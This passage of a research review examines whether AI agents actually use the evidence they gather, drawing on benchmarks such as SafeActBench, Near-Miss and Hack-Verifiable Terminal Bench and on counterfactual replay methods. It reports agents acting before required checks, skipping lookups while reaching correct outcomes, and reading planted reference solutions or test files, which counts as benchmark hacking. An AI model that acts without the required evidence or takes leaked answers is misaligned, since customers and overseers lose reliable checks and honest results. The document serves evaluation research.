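| Branching workflow | Take several actions, some of which depend on others | 132 | 65.9% | 34.1–65.9% |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scored highest overall, at 67.2%. It was almost always right about whether a proposed action should go ahead, but it failed two in five cases where it had to gather the evidence and take a single action itself.

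Those are different cases, so the single-action ones might be harder. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues gave three configurations the same 100 single-action cases in both forms. The agents judged correctly 95 to 99% of the time when shown the evidence and the proposed action, but succeeded 28 to 52% of the time when they had to do the work themselves. When judging, they also rejected all 24 proposals that contained a wrong argument, so they were not approving everything.

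In a further comparison, agents received a proposed action and had to decide whether to allow, block or defer it. The only planned difference between conditions was whether they also received the evidence or had to look it up. For most configurations the gap shrank to between 5 and 13 points, and GLM-5.2 in Inspect did better when it looked up the evidence itself. However, this comparison scored only the decision, so an agent that skipped half of the required lookups but chose correctly got full credit. Much of the earlier, larger gap may therefore come from the requirement for complete evidence and from having to work out the action, rather than from difficulty in judging evidence once agents have it.

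The timing of actions in the single-action cases supports the same conclusion. In 37.0% to 66.9% of runs where the agent attempted an action, it made its first attempt before the required evidence was complete. When the evidence was complete, nine of the ten configurations succeeded in 93.2% to 100% of runs, and the tenth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Inspect, succeeded in 83.3%. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code acted early in 38.8% of its attempts and never failed after completing its investigation.

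These cases require a median of six specific lookups, and an agent counts as acting prematurely whether it skips one of them or all of them. If an agent made each of six lookups 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all six in 61% of runs, which is about the rate Claude Opus 5 achieved. In one of the workflow cases, the same configuration made 21 information calls and correctly carried out three steps of a compliance filing. The fourth step failed because the agent had never read one required legal rule, which was an oversight in an investigation that was hardly perfunctory.

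The high success rate after a complete investigation is also weaker evidence of careful use than it looks, because acting is correct in all single-action cases. An agent that read all the required records and then acted regardless of what they contained would score 100%, so the success rate can't distinguish the careful refund agent from the routine one.

The routine agent should fail in the cases where the right decision is to decline. The configurations rarely failed these cases by acting. In 21.7 to 62.9% of runs, they declined but stopped before finishing the required investigation. Subtracting these runs from the total failures leaves 1.7 to 18.3% of runs that failed for any other reason, including wrongly trying to act. Some of those other failures were harmless. For example, when asked about backdating a refund, Claude Opus 5 found no proof of cancellation and declined, but it labelled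 its decision "block" when the correct label in the benchmark was "defer".

Lin and colleagues therefore warn against reading a low score on these cases as a rate of unsafe action. An agent that finds one disqualifying fact may already have enough reason to decline, in which case further lookups would not change its decision. But declining to act does not prove that the agents used the records they read. The cases that call for action and those that don't are different tasks with different wording, so an agent may be able to guess from the request alone that it should refuse.

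The harness also affects which errors an agent makes. When GLM-5.2 ran in its own harness, ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of single-action cases and failed to act in 1%. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. Its total failure rate was almost the same in both, at 68% and 69%. An operator worried about wrongful refunds would much prefer Inspect, but couldn't see this difference in the overall success rates.

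### Withholding or contradicting a record

Lin and colleagues then varied the evidence in 43 single-action cases and ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash on them, each model in its own family's harness. In one version, they made a decisive record unavailable but left the instructions and tools unchanged. Under the benchmark's rule, an agent that cannot establish a necessary fact should stop. The missing record reduced the rate of action by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5 to 53.5% of runs.

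In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action despite the missing record, the agent had called the tool that normally supplied it. Lin and colleagues point out that the call may have concerned another record or come after the action, so the count doesn't prove that all 65 agents saw the record was missing and acted anyway. All three models called that tool more often on average than in the unaltered cases, with DeepSeek's average rising from 1.12 calls to 2.57. An agent that hadn't found the record missing would have had little reason to keep calling the tool, though these averages include runs in which the agent eventually stopped instead of acting.

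For 22 of the cases, the researchers could also change a field so that the record ruled out the action. This reduced the rate of action by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points, so the agents' choices depended on the evidence, but only partly. In Inspect, DeepSeek and GLM still acted in 5 of 20 and 6 of 22 of these cases, respectively, even though the record ruled it out. In some of those cases, the agent may never have read the record.

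The figures for missing and contradictory records come from different groups of cases, so they don't show that a contradiction restrains agents more than a missing record does. On identical cases in Inspect, DeepSeek acted in 5 of 20 whether the record was missing or contradictory, and GLM acted in 5 of 22 with it missing and 6 of 22 with it contradictory. Each altered case ran only once per configuration, so the drops are informative as averages but don't show how any single case would turn out if repeated.

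Another set of experiments still left out the decisive record but varied what else the agent received. The table shows the number of cases, out of 43, in which each model acted. The urgency row for Qwen covers 42 cases.

| What the agent received, with the record missing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| The relevant tool responses, already collected | 18 | 14 | 13 |
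| The requester's claim that the record was satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| A note that the task was urgent | 18 | 18 | 23 |
| A warning that missing evidence does not imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |

The requester's claim had the largest effect. It made all three models much less willing to act, even though the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it in order. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the evidence than to absent evidence alone. Another possibility is that the claim showed the agent which record mattered, while the general warning did not. The models may also have learned to distrust people who vouch for their own paperwork. A neutral sentence naming the record and stating that it was unavailable would help separate these explanations, but the experiment had no such condition.

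The warning and the urgency note had no clear effect on any model. With 43 cases, an effect of ten points in either direction could easily go unnoticed, so the results do not show that such prompts are useless. Supplying the tool responses in advance reduced the counts for all three models, but only Qwen's reduction was clearly larger than chance would explain.

The researchers also added irrelevant records to the responses they supplied. When the decisive record was missing, these additions led the agents to make about one more information call per run but did not make them act less often. The rate of acting rose by 5 to 9 points, though the difference could be chance. An auditor who treated the number of lookups as a sign of caution would have rated these runs more highly without good reason.

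### Correct outcomes without the check

Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a customer asks its agent to cancel a flight they say they booked that morning. If the agent cancels the flight without checking the booking time, and the customer is telling the truth, the booking database still ends up correct. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) set out to count such cases, which they call near misses or latent failures.

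Rabinovich and colleagues built on ToolGuard, a system that turns a written policy into short programs that each check a planned action before it runs. The program for cancellations, for instance, calls a tool to fetch the booking date. After an agent had finished a task, they replayed the relevant program for every action that had changed the database. For each lookup the program made, they searched the trajectory before that action for the same lookup or another that would have returned the same information. If they found neither, and the task had still ended in the right state, they recorded a near miss.

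Six models attempted each of 50 airline tasks four times. The tasks came from a corrected edition of τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. Near misses made up between 8% and 17% of the runs in which the agent changed the database. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate, with 17 near misses in 98 such runs, and GPT-oss-120b had 8 in 93. The ranking of the models is uncertain because these counts are small. The denominator also includes runs that ended in the wrong state, so the share of apparently successful changes that lacked a check must be higher.

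Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it. They also changed flights without confirming that the customer still had a valid payment method on file, relying on the one in the original reservation, which was evidence about the right customer but out of date. Models that openly broke policy more often did not have more near misses, so a company can't use visible violations to estimate how many failures are hidden.

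The measured rate depends heavily on the program that searches the trajectory. One of the researchers read about 400 runs by Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5 and found near misses in 7% of each model's runs. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex reported 17% and 20%, because it failed to detect lookups the agents had made. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human labels exactly, and the main results use it. But nobody had labelled the other four models' runs, and policies outside this airline may be harder to search for.

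*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar measure to single actions rather than whole runs. In airline tasks that ended correctly, a standard agent without added safeguards made 25.4% of its successful changes without a required lookup. The rate was 47.6% in retail tasks. It was zero in telecom tasks, but that means little because the test for a prior lookup was so easy to satisfy there.

The failure rate is much higher when researchers define process failure more broadly. In *CXBENCH*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. The agent had to reach the right business result and also follow the rules on the way, for example by telling a bank customer that they must confirm a disputed transaction in writing. Of 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result but only 13.8% did so with no process failure, so 80.1%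 of the apparent successes broke at least one rule. This figure doesn't measure how often agents neglect evidence, because an agent that knows everything about the dispute can still forget to give the notice, and a single failed requirement, however minor, fails the whole run.

AgentPex, a tool for grading trajectories, also scores evidence and manners together. It uses a language model to extract explicit rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether the agent followed them. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) apply it to 424 τ²-bench trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all now old models. In their worked example, a customer with seven reservations asks the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent looks up the reservations, cancels the right two and receives the benchmark's full score of 1.0, but AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100.

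AgentPex flagged four lapses of style, such as the remark that the new itinerary "makes more sense", and four messages in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool at the same time. It also found that the agent never checked the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. Only this last finding concerns evidence, and that evidence is about the result of an action rather than the grounds for it. The finding also relies on a plan that a language model predicted for the task, so the agent skipped a step that was part of a reasonable guess about good procedure, not necessarily one required by a written rule. Anyone using AgentPex to study neglected evidence should look at the separate findings and disregard the total.

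### Changing the tools changes whether agents look

Agents that skip a step are often able to perform it. Shin's six models never followed the instruction to open files one at a time, but when Shin removed the tools that let them hand over the files as a batch, compliance rose to 75%. Part of this increase is nearly automatic, since an agent without a shortcut must either do the work or leave it undone. But the result shows that the models could read the files individually and that the available tools strongly influenced whether they did.

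Compliance also varied with the type of task. When instructed to do so, the models kept an audit trail in 97% of sessions but masked private data in only 4%. Shin attributes the difference to what training rewards. But the tasks differ in many other ways, including how much effort they take and whether a shortcut exists, so the comparison does not establish that cause.

People who read only the agents' replies could not tell which sessions had followed the procedure. Nine raters identified none of the 15 compliant sessions, and their agreement was barely better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Shin also claims to prove that no reader of the text, human or machine, could ever tell the difference. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which no analysis of a text can extract more information than the text contains. But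 the theorem does not show that a reply contains no information about the agent's conduct. For example, a summary that mentions a detail from the middle of the fortieth file is some evidence that the agent opened it.

An even smaller change to the tools can matter. The benchmark FACADE separately scores whether an agent gathered the information that would justify its action and whether the outcome was right. Its author, Philip Forshaw, reports that giving a single tool a new name and description turned agents from fully exploitable to fully compliant. An exploitable agent reaches correct outcomes without the necessary check, so a dishonest customer or an unusual case would defeat it. The effect appeared in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but its size varied. For models from two of the three companies, tasks with the same structure also gave significantly different safety results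 when they were set in a different field, with different vocabulary.

If agents decide whether to look partly based on a tool's label, then every rate in this kind of benchmark depends partly on the labels its designers chose. The early-action rates of 37.0 to 66.9% in SafeActBench might be lower with more suggestive tool names, or higher in a company whose tool names only its engineers understand. Label choice distorts comparisons between models on the same tools less than it distorts absolute rates, although Forshaw's results suggest that models differ in how strongly they respond to the wording.

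### Evidence on record and evidence relied on

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not have relied on a fact just because it is in the ledger. In one of their cases, GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the Codex harness, had to submit a filtered bibliography for a research review. Every required fact was in the ledger, and the agent had read a record that gave the bibliography's identifier as cites_filtered_v3, but it submitted cset_filtered_61.

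The evaluator caught this error only because the action had one correct identifier to compare with the one the agent submitted, and most decisions can't be checked that way.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they check the content of an observation. SafeActBench requires the observation to establish the fact, so a record that reads "separate purchase" would not support a refund for a duplicate. Near-Miss checks only whether a suitable lookup took place, and relies on comparing final states to catch an agent that looked and then did the wrong thing. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow a long document of standing rules, such as a company's personnel handbook, found agents that fail this way. It sorts most of its failures into four patterns. In one, the agent runs the check and ignores the result, although it has retrieved every fact it needed to decide correctly.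 In another, it skips the check and proceeds as if it had passed. A test for prior lookups would flag only the agent that skipped the check.

The ledger also does not verify that an observation is true. A fact counts as established once the right tool has returned it, and an agent gets no credit for doubting a database that is wrong. A separate benchmark, EnvTrustBench, covers stale or manipulated observations.

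The method also depends on a list of required facts written in advance. The program can detect that an agent missed a fact on the list, but the list has no entry for unexpected facts, such as a note in the billing record that the customer has already settled the dispute with the bank. A careful agent would stop after reading that note, but an agent that ignored it and issued the refund could still satisfy every listed requirement. An experimenter has to plant such a note to test whether an agent acts on it.

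## Planting useful information and seeing whether agents pick it up

In April 2026, a group of researchers planted the complete solution to an agent's task where the agent would come across it, a method they called solution injection.

### Seeing the solution and opening it

The experimenters used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, and in SWE-Bench Verified, agents fix reported bugs in real Python projects. For both, the experimenters put a script named solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, agents type commands to do everyday chores in simulated apps, such as those for payments and email. Here they added a command named "solution" and wrote in its documentation that it "returns the complete solution to this task".

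They scored two events separately. An agent discovers the solution when the file or command appears in its terminal output, for example in a directory listing. It interacts with the solution when it opens or runs the file, or calls the command. An agent can therefore discover a solution without seeing its contents. This mainly tests whether agents follow up a lead, rather than whether they read "separate purchase" and issue the refund anyway.

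The experimenters gave the agents up to ten attempts at each task. If an agent interacts with the solution in *c* of *n* attempts, interaction@*k* is the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes at least one interaction:

interaction@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Suppose the agent interacts in 3 of 10 attempts and *k* is 2. There are 45 possible pairs of attempts, and 21 of them come entirely from the seven attempts without an interaction, so interaction@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. Discovery@*k* is the same calculation with discoveries, and the score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

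The table shows discovery@1 followed by interaction@1, both as shares of single attempts. The models are gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the experimenters trained further on terminal tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% / 37% | 98% / 17% | 98% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% / 50% | 53% / 6% | 100% / 0.3% |
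| Command A Reasoning, further trained | 80% / 50% | 94% / 15% | 91% / 6% |

Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution at least once in 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. If its chance of doing so had been 37% per attempt on every task, that figure would have been 99%, so the chance must vary a good deal between tasks. The single-attempt figures are more relevant to an operator who runs an agent once.

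Agents failed many tasks they could have passed by using the planted solution, which takes one command to open. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b passed 44.5% of the time with no solution script, 56% with the script present but unmentioned, and 82% when told to find and run it. On the other two benchmarks, the planted solution changed the pass rates of gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 by less than three points.

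The differences between benchmarks are hard to interpret because the prompts differed. On Terminal-Bench, the instructions required the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task. In 44% of attempts, gpt-oss-120b saw the script's name but did not open it, which violated this instruction. The SWE-Bench prompt instead asked for a minimal change to the relevant code. The AppWorld prompt told the agent to call the help command, which lists the available commands, so the high discovery rate there does not show that agents notice useful information on their own.

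### What made agents more likely to look

Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of discoveries it followed up from about 18% to about 46% on Terminal-Bench, and from 2% to 18% on SWE-Bench. On AppWorld, the share stayed close to zero at every setting. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, had almost no effect.

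Agents also interacted more often when the experimenters removed the dedicated file-editing tool and left only the command line. On SWE-Bench, the interaction rate of gpt-oss-120b rose from 8% to 16% in the SWE-agent harness and from 11% to 17% in the Terminus harness. The experimenters suggest that an agent with a specialised tool falls back on the routine it learned with that tool, while an agent without one has to examine its surroundings.

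But in SWE-agent, removing the editor cut the share of unmodified SWE-Bench problems that gpt-oss-120b fixed from 51% to 6%. For tools, the experimenters' own figures contradict their claim that the configurations with the most interaction also do best on the original benchmarks.

The claim does hold for prompts. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the planted solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench attempts and passed 40% of the original tasks. Instructing it to investigate every file raised these figures to 37% and 44.5%. Asking the agent to explore before acting raised its scores on the three unmodified benchmarks by an average of 2.6 points, so exploring appears to help a little even when no solution has been planted.

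To study the effect of training, the experimenters fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on successful runs by gpt-oss-120b. They compared a version trained only on AppWorld tasks with one trained on a wider range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained model passed more often on a single attempt (44% against 35%), but over ten attempts it interacted with the solution in fewer tasks (27% against 42%). The training examples may have encouraged this, because the experimenters kept only the shortest successful run for each task, and a run in which the agent stops to read an unexpected file is rarely the shortest.

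On Terminal-Bench, the narrowly trained model also interacted with the file less often, in 41% of attempts against 50% for the broadly trained model. But it had discovered the file in only 65% of attempts, against 80%, so both models followed up about 63% of their discoveries. The gap there came from the narrowly trained model finding the file less often. The experimenters also tried three ways of training models to respond to surprises, such as removing and restoring files during the example runs, but none raised interaction rates.

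Other researchers describe a similar effect of training but focus on how agents explore. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), agents had up to 100 steps to explore an environment without a task. The paper attributes their poor coverage to training that rewards only completed tasks. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents struggle to understand an environment mainly because they explore too little, rather than because they retrieve poorly from memory. Solution injection can make exploration look like the smaller problem because a script in the working directory is very easy to find. Even so, gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning setting found the script in only 36% of SWE-Bench attempts.

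### Whether this is curiosity

The experimenters say their agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to this use of the word. One of them, Jürgen Schmidhuber, developed much of the theory of artificial curiosity that they draw on. In that tradition, a curious system predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, improves those predictions from what it observes, and chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them. The improvement must also persist beyond the model's current context window. Open-ended curiosity also requires the system to choose its own questions.

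Amayuelas and colleagues propose behavioural tests for each requirement. To test the choice of actions, they would offer an agent several options of similar value to its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. Solution injection is a poor test of this because opening the file is so valuable to the task that an agent with no interest in learning anything would still open it to finish sooner. An agent that opened every file because it was prompted to would also score highly without being curious in their sense.

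Amayuelas and colleagues nevertheless cite the injection results to support their claim that current agents do not measurably improve their predictions from what they observe. The results can't establish that, because the experimenters never asked an agent to predict anything. Amayuelas and colleagues also accept that a model may in effect update its predictions as observations accumulate in its context. Their criticism is a good reason to choose a more modest word, such as "noticing", but it does not explain why the agents left the file alone.

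### Inattention or scruple

A model trained not to cheat has reason to leave a file called "solution" alone, and developers do train models not to cheat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing traces of reference solutions from training environments and giving zero reward to submissions that a judging model classified as successful hacks. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) classes taking a fix from leaked project history as benchmark hacking and describes screening evaluation runs for it.

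Models do sometimes take such solutions. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that retrieved a fix from a project's history or copied a finished implementation from a build folder, until the developers removed those files. These reports make scruples a plausible explanation, but none of them concerns the models in the injection experiments, so they don't show that scruples explain those results.

The experimenters used GLM-4.7 to review the reasoning after each discovery in attempts where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 itself did not use the solution. It found no attempts in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which the agent stated a preference for its own approach. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning did not mention the solution in more than 96% of these attempts. In an AppWorld example, the agent listed "solution" among the available apps, then went straight on to the phone app.

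This is evidence of inattention, but the classification had no category for an agent that considered the file off limits, so such an agent would have had to be counted as preferring its own approach. Training could also have taught a model to ignore answer files without writing down a reason. Failing to mention the solution was less common on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b mentioned it but did not act on it in 45% of the attempts in question.

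Agents also interacted more when they reasoned more, which the experimenters think would be unlikely if the agents were deliberately avoiding the solution. But longer reasoning can also lead an agent to decide that a questionable action is acceptable. In a different experiment, after a warning about unintended shortcuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether running a reference solution would be one and decided that it was legitimate problem-solving.

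Changing the file's name had little effect. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the solution in 37.1% of attempts when the file was called solution.sh and 37.5% when it was called README.md, a name that agents see in almost every project. On SWE-Bench, the rate was 7% when the name identified the file as the solution to this specific task and included a request to read it first, compared with 8.4% for SOLUTION.sh. Splitting the solution across two files made no difference, but encrypting it and supplying a hint reduced interaction to about 20%.

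These variants show that the result does not depend on one file name or format. They do not rule out the possibility that agents avoid the answer because using it seems dishonest. Changing the name to README.md removes the word that might deter an honest agent, but it also removes the word that marks the file as important, and the two effects could cancel out. An agent that opens README.md also still finds an answer inside and may decide not to use it.

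### The same test on newer models

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer models with planted solutions but counted using a solution as a fault. They added an "admin" folder to each of 89 tasks from a later version of Terminal-Bench. Each folder contained the reference solution, the tests used for scoring and a README describing both. Monitoring software flagged any access to the planted files. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the solution or the tests.

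| Model | No added instruction | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told not to access solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |

After a general warning that named no file, all the agents except Gemini took the planted material about half as often. They could evidently tell that the warning covered the folder, and they held back. Scruples, or at least obedience, can therefore have a large effect on this kind of measurement. It is harder to say why agents left the files alone in the runs without an instruction, because Roth and colleagues did not measure how many of those agents had found the folder and had no condition in which agents were free to use it.

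In one run without an added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, found a reference implementation in them and matched it. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without the file. This would count as a success under solution injection, because the agent noticed something useful and acted on it, but it counts as cheating on this benchmark. The instructions did not specify which standard applied.

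Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had earlier planted answers in text games such as Wordle, in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. One of the models they tested, gpt-oss-120b, read the hidden answer in 11% of trajectories. That is well below its rate on Terminal-Bench, but the researchers had not told agents to investigate every file, and they had hidden the answer in a subfolder. They acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity rather than to cheat. They also found that most models took shortcuts more often as the games got harder, which suggests that some agents pass over a solution because they expect to manage without it.

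### How to separate the two explanations

An experimenter could test whether scruples keep agents from using the planted file by telling some agents that they may use anything in the workspace, including finished work by others. A second group would be told only that some files may be relevant, and a third would get neither message. The messages would not name the planted file. If permission raised the interaction rate well above the rate with the reminder, scruples would explain much of the gap. If the two messages had the same effect, inattention would be the better explanation.

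The existing experiments include only part of this comparison. When gpt-oss-120b first discovered the script, the experimenters inserted a message asking it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant. Interaction rose from 37% to 53%, so inattention probably explains some of the gap, although an agent could also take a question at that moment as a hint that it may use the file. Ordering the agent to find and run the script raised interaction to 95%, but the order both drew attention to the script and gave permission to use it, so the result can't separate the two effects.

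Planting information that nobody would call a solution avoids the problem. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases. Each case contained a lung nodule and a separate, more dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time when asked to report everything clinically significant. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

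Shin counts an omission only if the same model reported the same finding when asked openly, so the omission can't be explained by an inability to recognise the danger. There is no honest reason to conceal a collapsed lung, but the model may have interpreted the request as covering only the nodule. Shin also tested single prompts rather than agents choosing actions, though the same control would be easy to apply to agents. An experimenter could copy an agent's run at the point where it passes over a file, then ask the copy what it has seen that is relevant to the task and whether it may use it. If the copy named the file but said it was off limits, the original more likely avoided it for that reason, whereas if the copy said the file was free to use, the original had probably overlooked it.

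Failures in ordinary tasks also suggest that scruples are not the whole explanation. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failed AppWorld runs with no planted solution. In 11 of them, the agent acted before getting information it needed. In a recurring pattern, the agent found the right note or document but did not read it, and wrote code for the format it assumed the contents would have.

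## How to test whether a tool result changed an action

An agent that receives a passing test report may ship the software because the tests passed, or because it was going to ship anyway. To find out which, an experimenter can return the agent to the moment the report arrived, substitute a failing report, and see whether the agent still ships. Lin and colleagues made this kind of change to decisive records in SafeActBench, but they ran each altered case only once. A fuller test needs repeated runs and a harmless edit for comparison.

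### From a saved run to a comparison

The experimenter picks a consequential action from a saved trajectory and the observation that should have mattered most to it, then changes that observation and reruns the agent. The rerun has to begin right after the observation, before the agent has written anything about it. If the agent has already written "all tests pass", that sentence stays in its context when the experimenter changes the test report, and the agent may rely on that sentence instead of the new report.

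Before running the test, the experimenter writes down which action each version of the observation should lead to. For example, the agent should hold the release if the report shows a failure and ship it if the report shows a pass, however the report is worded. Without these predictions, the experimenter could count any change in action as a sign that the agent used the report, even a change in the wrong direction.

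The prediction also has to group actions that look different but have the same effect. An agent can hold a release by declining, asking an engineer or opening a bug report. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, argue that what an agent did and what it would have done should be compared by the meaning of the actions. In their example from a text game, option 2 is to hide from a bear in one scene and to face a lion in another, so an agent that picks option 2 both times has switched from caution to courage.

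The experimenter then replaces the observation and keeps everything else the same. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a study of unreliable tool results, gives the agent the same prompt, tools, permitted actions and sampling settings in every condition and varies only what the tool returns. An experimenter can also keep the stated fact the same and change only the source it is attributed to. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this in 450 tasks. Trusted and untrusted versions of the same statement led to different actions in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% with a supporting one.

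Comparing runs with and without a tool call doesn't show whether the result mattered, because making a call can affect an agent whatever comes back. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, measured this effect in models that zoom in on part of an image before answering a multiple-choice question. They tracked the correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer in the model's probabilities. In DeepEyes, the lead grew by an average of 0.41 when the call returned the requested part of the image and by 0.36 when the researchers substituted a part from elsewhere, so the right content added only about 0.05. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the lead grew by 0.20 with the requested part and hardly at all with the substitute, so nearly all of the gain came from what the image showed.

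As in the refund example, each version, including the unedited one, needs several runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so any difference between its runs comes from the model. The experimenter then compares the edited runs with the unedited ones and with runs under a null perturbation, such as rewording a passing report.

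### Five ways to intervene on a run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives this kind of test a formal basis, along with open-source software for running it. The software treats a run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on those before it. The trajectory is

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*].

The model samples each action *a*ₖ from its probabilities given *s*ₖ, the full context at that point. The tool returns the observation *o*ₖ, and *y* scores the outcome from 0 to 1, e.g. 1 if a faulty build ships. An intervention, written do(·), sets one variable to a chosen value, and the agent then makes all later decisions again. Repeated runs of the same intervention give a spread of outcomes.

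| Intervention | What it does | In the deployment example |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Redraws the action from the same model and context | Lets the agent decide again with nothing changed |
| do_action | Forces a chosen action | Makes the agent hold the release |
| do_observation | Replaces what the tool returned | Turns a passing report into a failing one |
| do_context | Edits the history | Removes an engineer's earlier remark that the build looked fine |
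| do_policy | Swaps in another model from that step on | Gives the same report to a different agent |

Replacing the observation is the central intervention for evidence use. The experimenter wants to know the size of

P(ship | do(*o*ₖ = failing)) − P(ship | do(*o*ₖ = passing)).

Ordinary logs can't show this difference, just as comparing recorded coding sessions couldn't, because builds that fail their tests also differ in other ways from builds that pass. But editing the report leaves the build unchanged. Sampling the action again without changing anything serves as a control, showing how much the outcome varies by chance.

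### A worked example with forty builds

Suppose an experimenter collects 40 builds that passed their tests and reruns a deployment agent three times for each build, starting from the moment the test report arrived. The agent sees the original report in one run, a version edited to show failures in another, and a passing report in different words in the third.

| Report | Builds shipped | Changed from ship to hold | Changed from hold to ship | p |
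|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, passing | 36 | – | – | – |
| Edited to show failures | 28 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| Passing, reworded | 34 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |

The p-values come from the exact form of McNemar's test, which looks only at the builds where the decision changed. With the failing report, there were 12 of these. If the edit had no effect, a change would be equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

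p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 0.039,

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one or two heads in twelve tosses. The rewording changed four decisions, split 3 to 1, which is well within what chance would produce.

The agent is sensitive to the test result at the usual threshold of 0.05, but it still ships 70% of the builds with failing tests, although the experimenter predicted that it should hold all of them. With only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%, but even 55% would be alarming. Sensitivity and adequacy are separate results, and an experimenter should report both. Readers who see only the p-value would think the agent is careful. If a manager sees only the 70% figure, they might conclude that the agent ignores its tests and remove the test step, even though it stops some bad releases.

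Showing that the failing report had more effect than the rewording requires comparing the two edited versions directly, build by build. The two separate p-values are not enough. The agent shipped 28 builds with the failing report and 34 with the reworded one. If it held six builds with the failing report that it shipped with the reworded one, and did the reverse for none, p is 0.031. If eight builds changed in the first direction and two in the other, the totals are the same but p is 0.11. The experimenter therefore has to record the decision for every build, not just the totals.

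More runs would give a firmer answer. If an agent has a 90% chance of shipping each build, two runs with identical reports will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases, or about 7 in 40. With ten runs per version, the experimenter could calculate each build's shipping rate under both versions and compare the two rates. The experimenter shouldn't treat those runs as 400 separate cases, because the ten runs of one build share that build's peculiarities.

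### Why a rewording belongs in the test

Models change their answers surprisingly often after harmless edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. The model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence. These rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the gender result alone doesn't show that the model treats men and women differently.

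Any edit to a fact also changes the wording, and the model may be responding to the wording. Rerunning the original prompt measures only how much the model's choices vary by chance, so it does not reveal this. Yang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by reanalysing an earlier study of medical triage. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than chance variation, but in 12 of those 14, its effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase. Only five of the 120 tests against paraphrases were significant, all for a version with more colourful language and all on the smaller of two models.

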